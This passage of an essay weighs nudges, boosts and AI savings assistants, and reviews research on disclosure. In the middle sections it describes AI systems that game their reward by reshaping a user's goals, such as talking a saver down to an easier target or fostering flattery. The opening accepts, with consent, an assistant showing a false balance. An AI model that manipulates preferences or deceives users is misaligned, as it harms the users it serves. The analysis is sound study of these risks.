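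She could get most of the benefit without a lie if the assistant showed her a figure labeled "available to spend", which leaves out her savings, and told her the full balance whenever she asked. If she still insists on the false balance, it is acceptable under the consent view, but her agreement should state what the assistant will lie about and the date the lying ends, and the assistant should tell her the truth if she says she needs it.

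## The view that people should be equipped, not steered

Even steering that the woman asked for may leave her no better at saving than she was in January. If the assistant shuts down, the transfers and reminders stop, and she has gained only the money already in her account. Some psychologists and philosophers therefore think help should make people better able to decide and act for themselves, and a few want to design AI assistants to do this.

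### Boosts and the removal test

A boost is an intervention that builds a person's skill at deciding instead of arranging the decision for her. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) set out the distinction in *Nudging and Boosting*. A default changes what people do but leaves their abilities unchanged. After a boost, the person chooses whether to use the ability she has improved. Because a boost needs her attention and effort, it can't work without her knowledge, and she can decline to take part if she dislikes its aim.

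Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, give an example from medicine. Suppose that 10 percent of a clinic's patients have sepsis, and that certain symptoms appear in 80 percent of patients who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. The chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis is much easier to work out by imagining 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those show the symptoms, as do nine of the other 90. So eight of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47 percent, have sepsis. A health authority that publishes such counts provides a short-term boost, which helps with that problem only. A long-term boost teaches people to convert percentages into counts themselves. People who took one computer tutorial that did this had lost none of the skill 15 weeks later.

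Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose telling nudges from boosts by removing the intervention and keeping everything else the same. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behavior lasts, it was more likely a boost. By this test the automatic transfer is a nudge, since the woman would probably start missing months again once it stopped. They add that a nudge repeated for years can become a boost by leaving a habit behind, which seems generous because a person can pick up a habit without understanding it. The test is also slow. If she saves in 30 percent of months without help and 70 percent with it, showing the difference reliably takes around 20 months of each.

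They also sketch a boost for retirement saving to compare with Save More Tomorrow. One part would teach simple rules instead of financial theory. In one trial, owners of very small businesses learned rules such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers and moving cash between them only with a written IOU. This training improved their finances more than a standard accounting course did. The other part would strengthen people's connection to their future selves. In one set of experiments, people who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves were more likely to choose money later over money now.

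Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff don't claim that their boost would raise savings more than Save More Tomorrow does. If a bank shows a customer an aged portrait of herself at the right moment, that is closer to a nudge. It becomes a boost only if she learns to picture herself at 70 whenever she wants to.

Sunstein replied that some of the best nudges are boosts, since labels and reminders also help people choose for themselves. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff agree that such nudges largely overlap with short-term boosts. But a skill, unlike a label, helps people wherever they go. They also disagree with him about how bad people are at making decisions. Herzog and Hertwig point out that the bias research behind nudging mostly gave people written scenarios, with little practice or feedback. Earlier experiments that provided practice found people to be fairly good intuitive statisticians. The argument is reasonable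 when people are judging risks, but it matters less for someone who already knows that she should save.

### Redesigning one's own surroundings

Her difficulty is closer to the one that self-nudging addresses. Samuli Reijula and Ralph Hertwig use this term for the practice of learning how nudges work and applying them to oneself. For example, someone who knows that shops put chocolate by the till can put his own chocolate out of sight, and someone who checks her phone too often can turn off its notifications.

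Herzog and Hertwig describe an app called one sec, which lets users name the apps they want to use less. Whenever they try to open one of those apps, it makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they want to go on. After six weeks, users were opening those apps 57 percent less often, and they were more satisfied with their use of social media. These users had chosen to restrain themselves, so the figure shows little about how such a pause would affect people who hadn't.

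The app one sec is still a nudge by the removal test, because a user who deletes it may well go back to scrolling. But she keeps the knowledge that a short delay helps, which she can also use when shopping online. Self-nudging also avoids a problem with the consent view, which is that a person might approve a method without knowing why it works, whereas someone who hides her own chocolate knows why hiding it helps. She can also undo the arrangement whenever she likes, which a strict commitment device would not allow.

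### Sugden's opportunity view

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff write largely for policymakers, who would decide which skills are worth teaching. Robert Sugden rejects the policymaker's standpoint. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he objects that economists tend to address their advice to an imagined benevolent planner, who looks at people's lives from outside and asks what would be best for them. Sugden instead addresses the people themselves and asks what rules each of them could accept as being in their own interest. He favors rules that give people as much opportunity as possible to get whatever they turn out to want, through exchanges that benefit both sides.

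Equipping people to make their own choices doesn't require them to have consistent preferences. Thaler and Sunstein treat inconsistency as a sign of error and try to work out what a person would choose without the error. Sugden doubts that people have a consistent set of preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. A woman who wants a flat in January but by March wants a holiday may want different things at different times and regard both wishes as her own. If she can act on each wish when she has it, nobody needs to decide which is her real preference.

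The view is less helpful when a person wants fewer options. Sugden suspects that few people do, but many of the bank clients in the Philippines and most people in the American phone study chose to restrict themselves. He could reply that a lock is one more product people can buy if they want it. That would justify selling her the lock, but it doesn't settle whether the seller should open it when she asks in March. Opportunity also doesn't include skill, since a market could offer her every savings product there is without making her any better at choosing among them.

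### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus (2025) argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that modern life presents people with so many decisions that without help they may lose agency, the ability to act effectively. But if software frames their choices for them, they may lose autonomy, by which he means ownership of their own judgments. He accepts that people will need AI to cope, and that nobody can consider every choice without defaults, but he objects to AI systems that nudge people across most of their lives.

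Koralus illustrates his worry with pensions. For much of the 20th century, many employees could count on an employer's pension that required little thought from them. When that changed, ignoring pensions became costly. He suspects that the old schemes had made people less able to adapt, and asks whether automatic enrollment will do the same. It puts many people's savings into index funds, and if these ever become a bad choice, people who never chose them may be slow to respond. His argument is about risk, and he offers no evidence that enrolled employees have become less adaptable.

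His other worry is accountability, because people who each see something different have no common experience to complain about. At the extreme, each person would get a different nudge, and everyone would get the same notice that their AI may be nudging them, which would be as useless as a cookie banner.

Koralus wants assistants to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that the student has faced the main questions and can answer them in her own way, without trying to win her over to a position. He calls the aim erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for "question"), a state in which a person's judgment would stay the same if she considered further relevant questions. Suppose a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would order the same after an hour's thought. This choice is stable. But if the delivery app displays what is most popular in his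 area, he may worry about missing out and instead order something he wouldn't defend on reflection.

The list of relevant questions has to be limited, or nobody would ever decide anything. A man enjoying dinner with friends, for example, doesn't have to ask whether better friends are dining elsewhere. Koralus would take the list from communities that share a practice of seeking the truth, and let users choose which communities to draw on. He would also have users control their assistants and keep their conversations private. He concedes that turning these design principles into a working system raises serious conceptual and technical problems.

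### The danger of an engine that works

The Cosmos Institute, whose grants supported Koralus's paper, attacks choice engines more directly in *Brave New Nudge*. Its main concern is engines that give excellent advice, whereas most critics worry about engines that are biased or serve their owners. The better the advice, the more sensible it is to follow, and the more a person follows it, the less she practices weighing things for herself. Her judgment then falls further behind the engine's, which gives her still more reason to defer. Sunstein would count each step as a gain in welfare, and she could opt out at any point, but after ten years she might no longer have the judgment to know when to do so. She would also be easy to exploit with an engine built for that purpose.

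The essay cites three studies as early evidence. In one, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on exams they took without it. Another found that experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI tools while believing that the tools sped them up. A third found that people who knew more about AI were less accurate in judging how well they had done with its help. The second and third studies concern speed and self-assessment, so they don't show that anyone lost a skill. The school experiment is relevant, but the students were learning something new, and the essay is about adults losing judgment they already have.

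Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. It largely removed the loss on the exam, and students who used it did about as well as those who had no AI. This is some of the best evidence for assistants that prompt people to think, but it comes from practice sessions in high-school mathematics. An exam has right answers, so it is easier to tell whether a student learned anything than whether someone has become a better judge of how much to save.

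The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. She gives up very little judgment if software moves $200 a month for her, but a great deal if it decides that she should save for a flat rather than a course in Lisbon. Her balance at the end of the year won't reflect that loss, even if it is higher.

### What the assistant would do in the savings case

An assistant built to equip the woman would first show her the records of her saving and spending and ask what she notices. She might see that she missed saving in five months out of eight, and that in each of those five she spent heavily in the week after payday. The assistant would explain that money in a current account is easy to spend, and how an if-then plan works. It would have no reason to work out which evenings she was tired. She might then move her spending money to a second account, like the business owners with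 their two drawers, or set up the automatic transfer at her bank herself. After a few months the assistant would, with her agreement, stop prompting her and see whether she kept saving.

In March, when she wants to stop the transfers, it could ask one question she is free to ignore, such as whether anything has changed since January. If the boiler has broken, she will say so or cancel. If she is only tempted by a sale, the question may be enough for her to notice this.

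Koralus's questions are better suited to the decision in March than to the trouble she had in January. They help a person find out what she thinks, but she already thinks she should save, and more reflection won't necessarily get her to act on it. Self-nudging is more useful here because it changes what happens on payday. She may therefore end up with the same automatic transfer as under the consent view, but she would know why it works and could set up another without the assistant.

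### How boosts compare with nudges in trials

Researchers have made few direct comparisons of nudges and boosts, and one of the first took place on three wards of a Dutch hospital in 2019. For the nudge, Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, put up posters on one ward that presented clean hands as part of caring for patients, with the slogan "in good hands". Posters on another ward served as the boost and gave the risks as counts, for instance that one patient in twenty catches an infection in the hospital. The third ward got no posters. Both kinds of poster led nurses to clean their hands more often. The nudge had the larger effect at first, but there were signs that the boost's effect lasted longer after the posters came down.

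That is the pattern Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would predict, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had only one ward, so any difference between wards could be mistaken for an effect of the posters, and the experiment lasted only four weeks. Van Roekel and colleagues acknowledge that each poster contained elements of the other approach. A statistic on a poster is also a very small boost, since the nurses didn't practice anything.

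A conference poster by Krawiec (2023), *Nudges Vs Boosts*, reports that people who received a boost made better choices about money than a control group across two waves of testing, while nudges were less effective. Caballero and Ploner (2022) tested both approaches in a virtual experiment on energy use. All the interventions worked equally well for participants with high household incomes, but boosting had harmful effects in the low-income group. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that very few studies have followed boosts over the long term, which is a serious gap because lasting effects are the main advantage boosts are supposed to have.

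### Effort, and who benefits

Boosts take time. If the woman spends 15 minutes with her assistant every payday, that is three hours a year, whereas she could approve a transfer once in two minutes. Herzog and Hertwig accept that boosts are unlikely to work on people who lack the ability or motivation to learn, and may therefore widen inequality. Somebody with two jobs and no spare money may need help most and have the least time for lessons. Defaults have a similar problem, since opting out of a bad one also takes effort. An AI tutor could make lessons cheaper and fit them around a person's day, but the person would still have to do the learning.

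Talk of skills can also shift blame onto individuals. Credit card companies have pushed for financial literacy classes in schools, which critics see as a way to avoid regulation. A bank could teach its customers to budget while still charging them high overdraft fees. A company that sells an AI assistant by subscription also has a reason not to teach well, because customers who learn to manage without it may cancel.

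One compromise, known as "nudge plus", is to have people reflect before nudging them. Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment with a hypothetical food delivery service. Researchers asked people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then made the greenest order the default. This changed people's intended orders more than any other intervention tested. An assistant could do the same by asking the woman what she wants the money for and offering the transfer only after she answers. This would take her a few minutes once instead of three hours a year, but she would learn correspondingly less.

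### Questions that steer

An assistant can also steer with questions. "What will your sister think if you miss the deposit again?" is a guilt trip. Steering is harder to notice when the questions are fair. Asking the woman what she could buy in June if she saved, for example, will make her keener to save than asking what she would have to give up until then. Koralus concedes that a manipulator can look just like a philosopher, and that a tutor's own opinions influence which questions come up. He answers that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth, not merely trying to get her to save. That answer depends heavily on the designer's aims, which users can't see.

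But his own standard suggests a way to check for steering. If her judgment is stable, the order in which she hears two fair questions shouldn't change it. A developer could randomize the order across many users, or add the strongest question on the other side, and compare what people decide. If those who start with June save far more than those who start with the sacrifice, the questions are steering them. An assistant that only recommends a savings plan gives her no comparable way to find out how firmly she holds the resulting view.

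## Whether a stated goal can justify steering

An assistant might set up a transfer, send reminders or teach a woman to budget because she said she wanted to save. Sunstein's paternalism relies on people's own goals, the consent view relies on their instructions, and even an assistant that only teaches needs to know what she is trying to do. All these defenses of steering are weaker if what she said is a poor guide to what she wants.

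### Insincere and unfinished goals

People sometimes state a goal because it sounds good to the listener. Hausman describes a friend with borderline diabetes who confesses that she ate two helpings of chocolate mousse and wishes she had more self-control. She may mean it, but Hausman allows that she could also be a repressed epicure who has not shaken off an ascetic upbringing, so that the ideal she professes is not really hers. In that case, an assistant that took her confession at face value would steer her away from something she values.

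The example shows that this can happen but not how often. One way to test a stated goal is to look at what the person will give up for it. A person gives up nothing by telling an assistant "I should save more," but bank clients in the Philippines locked up their own money, and Americans in the phone study would forgo a few dollars to keep their limits.

Even a sincere goal usually leaves gaps for the system to fill. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) analyzes a scene in which a user worried about his job talks to a language model about a report he has to write. When he refuses but keeps talking, the model concludes that he would prefer to finish the report first and rest afterward, though he never said so. The paper argues that some such misreading would remain even if users were perfectly rational and their goals unambiguous, but this is a theoretical claim, not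 a measurement. A savings assistant faces the same problem when the woman ignores three reminders but doesn't turn them off. She might want a different kind of help or have lost interest in saving.

### Goals that are out of date or leave out the cost

An assistant that learns a person's goals once and then pursues them gets worse as the person changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes this point about systems that align strongly with users' past preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned what he wanted when he approved of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits, although he might have come to question them without it.

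Updating the goal from time to time may not help. If the chatbot has kept Charlie from changing, he will give the same answer when it asks again, which will seem to confirm the goal. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A stated goal may also leave out what the person would have to give up to reach it. The assistant can't tell from "I want to save $200 a month" whether she would give up dinners with friends to do it. She may not have thought about that, but the assistant can ask. Asking is less useful when the person accepts a sacrifice in advance and then finds it unbearable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that serves only his original ambition would keep him writing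 poetry indefinitely, even though it makes him unhappy.

### When the question shapes the answer

The way someone asks can also change what people say they want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Some students said how much money they would want instead of a coffee mug. Others received the mug and said what price they would sell it back for. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The difference looks irrational, but neither figure is obviously mistaken.

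What people say they want can also depend on when they are asked. In another study, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even though the snacks would arrive at the same time. An assistant could likewise get a different figure from the woman if it asked about her goals on payday rather than the night before rent is due.

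Sometimes a person has no preference until somebody influences it, as with Mary, who liked whichever health plan her employer had chosen for her. In a similar example from Sunstein, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation, and would follow his doctor's advice and be content either way. Sugden (2017) points out that if being content afterward is what counts, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision makes him better off by his own judgment. Sunstein admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with nudges that succeed by altering preferences, and recalls the end of *1984*, in which the hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks it matters whether people approve of the result.

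### Whether there is a hidden rational self

Thaler and Sunstein deal with inconsistent answers by asking what a person would choose if she had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Hausman called this preference purification.

Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, to test whether removing the faults would reveal a single preference. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. He knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle how much health matters compared with pleasure. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whatever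 is in front, as Joe does.

Even if a rational person must rank cake and fruit in the same order wherever the food is placed, SuperReasoner could meet that requirement by picking a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. But if he had to invent the ranking, Joe did not already have it, so the planner has no hidden preference to recover.

The objection has limits. When two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who chooses the more expensive one has probably made a mistake. Hausman adds the case of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. A planner can correct a false belief or a needless expense without any theory of the person's true self. Steering someone to save more and spend less is a harder case because she gives up something she also wants.

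Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that a helper can often tell what matters to someone without assuming they have a second, inner self. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, those are facts about Joe himself, and he can confirm or dispute the helper's account of them. By this argument, a considered statement is enough to show what matters to someone. The woman who looks at her accounts in January and says she wants to save $200 a month is expressing her own view, not that of a hypothetical self.

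Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answer that what people say on reflection depends on context too. In front of the mirror, Joe notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks life should have room for spontaneity, and if he had brought too little money for cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. If someone asked him which situation shows the real Joe, his answer might also depend on where he was at the time.

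This is a good reason not to treat the January statement as a discovery about what the woman really wants, or her March spending as an error. But the statement can still work as a decision. A person who signs a lease settles where she will live without proving that deep down she prefers the flat. In the same way, the woman can settle on $200 and ask for help with it, and the assistant can act on that until she changes her mind. Her statement therefore supports steering she asked for much better than it supports steering by a planner who infers goals from her behavior and claims to act on her behalf.

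In his later work, Hausman drops the idea of an inner agent and defends nudges with rules of thumb about prudence. Putting healthy food at the front will do little harm and will probably benefit many people, even though nobody knows whether it benefits any particular customer. That may be enough for a cafeteria, but this defense justifies steering people by appeal to what is usually good for them, and their stated goals play no part in it.

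### When the assistant can change the goal

The weaknesses described so far would exist even without steering. An adaptive assistant adds another because its steering can change the person's goal. If the new goal is easy, the assistant will easily succeed.

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. In the standard model of an AI system that learns by trial and error, the system takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. The system looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest total score. In Carroll and colleagues' model, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the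 world.

If a person's scoring can change, somebody has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the idea, so the first time costs the system 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then awards 100 points every time. From the third time on, the system's total is positive, so converting him scores better than doing nothing. The original Bob would never choose to see conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob always would, so no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

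The savings case can work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's target can be either $200 or $50 a month. If the assistant helps her save, she reaches the $200 target in 42 percent of months. If it instead spends the first month persuading her that $50 is plenty, she gets no help saving that month and has a 30 percent chance of reaching $200. After that her target is $50, which she reaches in 90 percent of months. For simplicity, she saves either the whole target or nothing. The table shows the expected results over a year.

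| What the assistant does | Months she meets the target she has at the time | Months she saves $200 | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her save $200 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $1,008 |
| Talks her down to $50 | 10.2 | 0.3 | $555 |

An assistant that earns a point whenever a saver meets her current monthly target earns twice as many points by lowering the target, although she ends up with little more than half the money. She may also be pleased, since she now succeeds nearly every month. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar outcome for Alice, who asks for help with eating healthily. Her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat better, and she ends up truly satisfied.

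The assistant can learn to do this without wanting to or having any notion of deceiving her, simply by trying different messages and repeating those that precede high scores. The result also depends on how many months it plans for. Over one month, helping her scores 0.42 and talking her down scores 0.30, but over two months, helping her scores 0.84 and talking her down scores 1.20. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average score is higher after the change, a system that scores by current preferences and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause it.

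We also cannot tell from the scores alone whether changing her target is wrong. If she had been meeting the $200 target by running up credit card debt, a good friend might talk her down to $50, and the numbers in the first column could be the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, some of which look sinister or benign depending on the backstory.

### Eight rules and where each one fails

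Carroll and colleagues then compare eight rules for scoring a system when preferences change. The table applies them to the savings assistant.

| Rule | How it scores the assistant | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the target she has each month | It rewards lowering the target |
| Final reward | By the target she has at the end | It permits any influence that leaves her satisfied |
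| Initial reward | By her January target | It ignores good reasons to change, and could keep Derek writing poetry |
| Natural shifts | By the targets she would have had without the assistant | It gives up on helping her find better goals, and can still harm Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her current target, if her targets change just as they would have without the assistant | It often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |
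| Myopic reward | By the immediate result only | It can reward tricks that work once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgment |
| ParetoUD | By every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as with no assistant | It may also leave nothing to do |

Neither a short nor a long planning horizon is safe in general. If the assistant in the example planned only for the immediate result, it would help her. But a system that plans this way will keep using clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and reduces trust only later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

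ParetoUD is the most cautious of the rules. It allows only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", the "UD" in its name. From these, the system picks one that no other allowed policy can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. In the savings case, the version of her who wants to save $50 might object to constant pressure to save $200. A monthly summary of her spending would probably pass because it is useful with either target. The rule protects her well but excludes much of the help she might want from an assistant.

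A version of this problem already arises with chatbots. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final-reward rule, because people rate an answer after it has affected them, and suggest that it may help explain why chatbots flatter people. Their examples are deliberately simple and use no data from real users, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible preferences, which strengthens the result because the difficulty remains even with that knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose goals change, even without a theory of how to do it.

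### Limits on how far a system may move someone

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a middle position between forbidding all influence and allowing any amount of it. Its "bounded influence" limits how much and how quickly a system may shift a person's preferences. The designer measures the distance between the person's expected preferences with the assistant and those she would have had under a baseline, at each point in time, and adds up the distances. If her target would have drifted to $180 by June without the assistant and is $50 with it, the gap that month is $130.

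Unlike the constrained rule, this allows some influence, but the designer still has to choose the baseline and the size of the limit. A limit on distance alone would also treat good and bad changes alike. It could stop an assistant from showing her that she needs to save much more for retirement, yet let a bank's assistant shift her a little toward borrowing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls such a gradual shift toward the system's own ends "preference laundering", because the system seems to serve wishes that it has shaped.

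A shift can also happen without a reward. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how people's beliefs, confidence and behavior may drift together over repeated conversations with AI. Someone might begin by exploring political arguments with a chatbot and end up sharing its claims without checking them.

### Keeping the goal hers

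To check whether the assistant has changed her goal, the developer can pause its messages for, say, a month, then ask her in neutral words how much she wants to save and, on another day, how much she could do without. If her answers roughly agree with each other and with what she said in January, the goal is probably firm. If she now says $50 and can't explain the change, the developer should look at what the assistant told her. A pause won't reveal a change that has already become permanent, so the developer should also compare people who use the assistant with similar people who don't. If savings targets fall mainly among the users, the assistant is the likely cause.

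She should also be able to see and edit the goal. A useful record would contain the amount and end date she agreed to, the reason she gave, and anything she refuses to give up, such as dinners with friends. It would show who proposed each change, so she could spot the assistant's guesses about what she meant. The end date would prompt the assistant to ask again before the goal became outdated. She could also say in advance when it may suggest a different target, for instance if she goes into debt. Carroll and colleagues note that their model doesn't explicitly represent such wishes about how one's own preferences may change.

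Finally, the developer should never reward the system for changing the goal. It also shouldn't penalize every change, because the assistant would then gain by holding her to $200 when she wants to stop. One solution is that if her target moves, the assistant keeps receiving the score it would have expected at the old target (0.42 a month in the example), whatever happens next. Talking her into a lower target in the first month then earns 4.9 points over the year instead of 10.2, slightly less than the 5.0 for helping her. If she lowers the target herself, the assistant loses nothing. It can learn how to help with a $50 target from people who chose that figure without any steering.

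## Whether nudges survive disclosure, and which ones people approve of

The woman can read and edit her savings goal, so she can see what the assistant is trying to get her to do, but not how. In 2009 Luc Bovens wrote that the techniques behind nudging "work best in the dark". If he is right, fewer people will follow a nudge when its designer explains it.

Bovens wanted nudges to be open enough that anyone who wished could detect them. Hausman and Welch think governments should tell people about attempts to exploit their mental weaknesses, even if disclosure makes the attempts less effective. In practice, though, a company that expects to lose by disclosing a nudge is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

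Bovens's test is whether an attentive person could spot the nudge. A cafeteria that puts fruit first passes, since any customer can see the order. The assistant's guilt-laden message fails because the woman can't work out why it came that evening unless the designer tells her.

### Why disclosure could help or hurt

Suppose the assistant has set up the automatic transfer and now adds a notice explaining why the money moves unless she stops it. If the transfer works through inertia, the notice could weaken it by getting her to think about something she would otherwise have left alone. The notice could also provoke reactance, the urge to resist when people feel their freedom is being restricted, and she might cancel the transfer just to show that she can.

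But if people treat a default as advice, an explanation makes the advice clearer and may lead more of them to take it. Disclosure could also make no difference, since people tend to think that manipulation works mainly on others. In *Do people like financial nudges?*, van den Akker and Sunstein (2025) suggest that disclosure could strengthen a nudge when people support its aim and weaken it when they don't. If so, someone who has asked for help with her own goal has less reason to resist a disclosed nudge than someone whose employer or government picked the goal.

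### What the pooled trials found

In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments that compared nudges with and without a disclosure. The experiments came from 23 publications, with 117 effects and 15,855 participants. Of these effects, 55 concern what people did, and the rest concern their intentions and perceptions, such as whether they felt a nudge threatened their freedom.

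On average, disclosing a nudge increased the behavior it was meant to encourage by 0.12 standard deviations. If half of people keep an undisclosed default, an effect of that size means about 55 percent keep a disclosed one. Disclosure had no reliable effect on intentions or perceptions.

The effect of disclosure on behavior is small by the usual standards, and Bruns and colleagues' own checks cast doubt on it, although they call it robust and medium-sized. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations, under different methods and for two subsets of the data.

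| Estimate | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All behavioral effects, no correction | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| PET correction for bias | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| PEESE correction for bias | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Preregistered tests only | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Field experiments only | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |

PET and PEESE correct for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. They estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found, and here both estimates are close to zero. A selection model instead estimates how the chance of publication depends on whether a result is statistically significant. Bruns and colleagues take its high figure as a sign that significant results are underrepresented, the reverse of the usual bias. That is possible in this field, since researchers who want to show that nudges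 survive disclosure may welcome a null result. Because reasonable corrections point in opposite directions, we can't tell from these data whether disclosure helps or hurts, though a large average loss looks unlikely.

Comparing disclosed with undisclosed nudges also can't show that a nudge survives disclosure if the nudge never worked. Using only the experiments that included a group with no nudge, Bruns and colleagues measured how far each kind of nudge moved people from that baseline, and the two kinds did not differ reliably. This removes the evidence that disclosure helps, but it doesn't show that disclosure is harmless, because a modest loss of effect could easily go undetected in the smaller set of studies.

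The evidence is also narrow. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, and only one effect concerns the type of nudge that includes reminders. Only two effects come from field experiments, both about food. Much less evidence therefore applies to an assistant that sends messages than to one that sets up a transfer.

### What people take from a disclosure

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews much of the same research and finds that the experiments almost unanimously show that disclosure doesn't make nudges less effective. He gives reasons not to rely too heavily on these experiments, including that many participants don't understand the disclosures. In several experiments, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option when nobody mentioned it, and almost 60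 percent noticed when a disclosure pointed it out.

The disclosed and undisclosed groups in these experiments may therefore have differed less than the labels suggest. Suppose a default raises saving by ten percentage points among people who don't notice it and by five among people who do. If disclosure increases the share who notice from 33 to 60 percent, the average effect falls only from 8.4 points to 7. Most of these experiments could not detect such a small loss, even though noticing the default halves its effect in this example. Michaelsen does cite a few studies in which people who understood the nudge acted much like everyone else, which is some evidence against this possibility.

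A disclosure can itself change behavior. Michaelsen describes an experiment that tested a disclosure and the default it described, separately and together. The disclosure alone changed behavior slightly more than the default alone, and the two together had a larger effect. He calls this a "double nudge". In the most common task in this research, participants decide whether to answer extra survey questions for little or no pay, and some disclosures told them how much this would help the researchers. Participants often came from online panels, where they depend on researchers for payment and good ratings.

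Bruns and colleagues suspect that such requests inflated their average. The studies they could not classify by topic, several of which included such requests, had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for studies of the environment, health and helping others. Some of the apparent benefit of disclosure may therefore come from participants wanting to please the researcher, which a bank's customers have no reason to do.

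Disclosure weakened the nudge in a few experiments. Gråd and colleagues gave people a 50-cent bonus, with a default that favored donating some of it to charity. The share who donated something was 62 percent without a disclosure and 50 percent with one. In an imaginary apartment purchase, a disclosure reduced how often people chose luxury fittings but not how often they chose green ones. Disclosure also weakened a nudge toward a risky lottery.

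Michaelsen speculates that disclosure changes behavior when the nudge conflicts with a person's values or interests. The luxury fittings and the lottery fit this idea fairly well. The charity result is harder to interpret, since many people approve of giving but would rather keep the money. If he is right, disclosure would weaken nudges that conflict with people's goals and leave the others working. If a guilt-laden message stopped working once the woman knew why it came at ten in the evening, that would suggest it conflicted with her values or interests. But a message could also keep working because she never read the explanation.

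The timing of disclosure also matters. In some experiments, people thought worse of whoever had set a default if they learned about it only after choosing. Most studies of disclosure beforehand found little or no such effect. An assistant that discloses a nudge only when caught may therefore lose more trust than one that does so beforehand.

Most of these choices also cost participants very little. Michaelsen singles out one exception, an experiment in which a default encouraged people to give €8 of a €10 fee to climate protection. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues concluded from it that a default can be disclosed and still work. But even €8 is small compared with a transfer of $200 every month.

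### People who dislike being steered

An average effect near zero could hide opposite reactions in different people. The €8 experiment found no evidence that people prone to reactance responded differently to disclosure. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, thought such a difference might appear only among people who take their time over a decision.

They asked 623 people online to split €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and paid out one response in ten. One group saw a slider preset to give the whole €10, another saw it preset to zero, and a third saw no preset amount. Two more groups saw the €10 preset with a sentence, in ordinary type for one group and bold for the other, saying that the amount had been chosen using scientific findings to maximize donations. The table shows how many people in the faster and slower halves of each €10-preset group gave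 the full amount.

| Participants | No disclosure | Disclosure in ordinary type | Disclosure in bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 19 percent | 28 percent | 26 percent |
| Faster half | 25 percent | 27 percent | 24 percent |
| Slower half | 13 percent | 30 percent | 29 percent |

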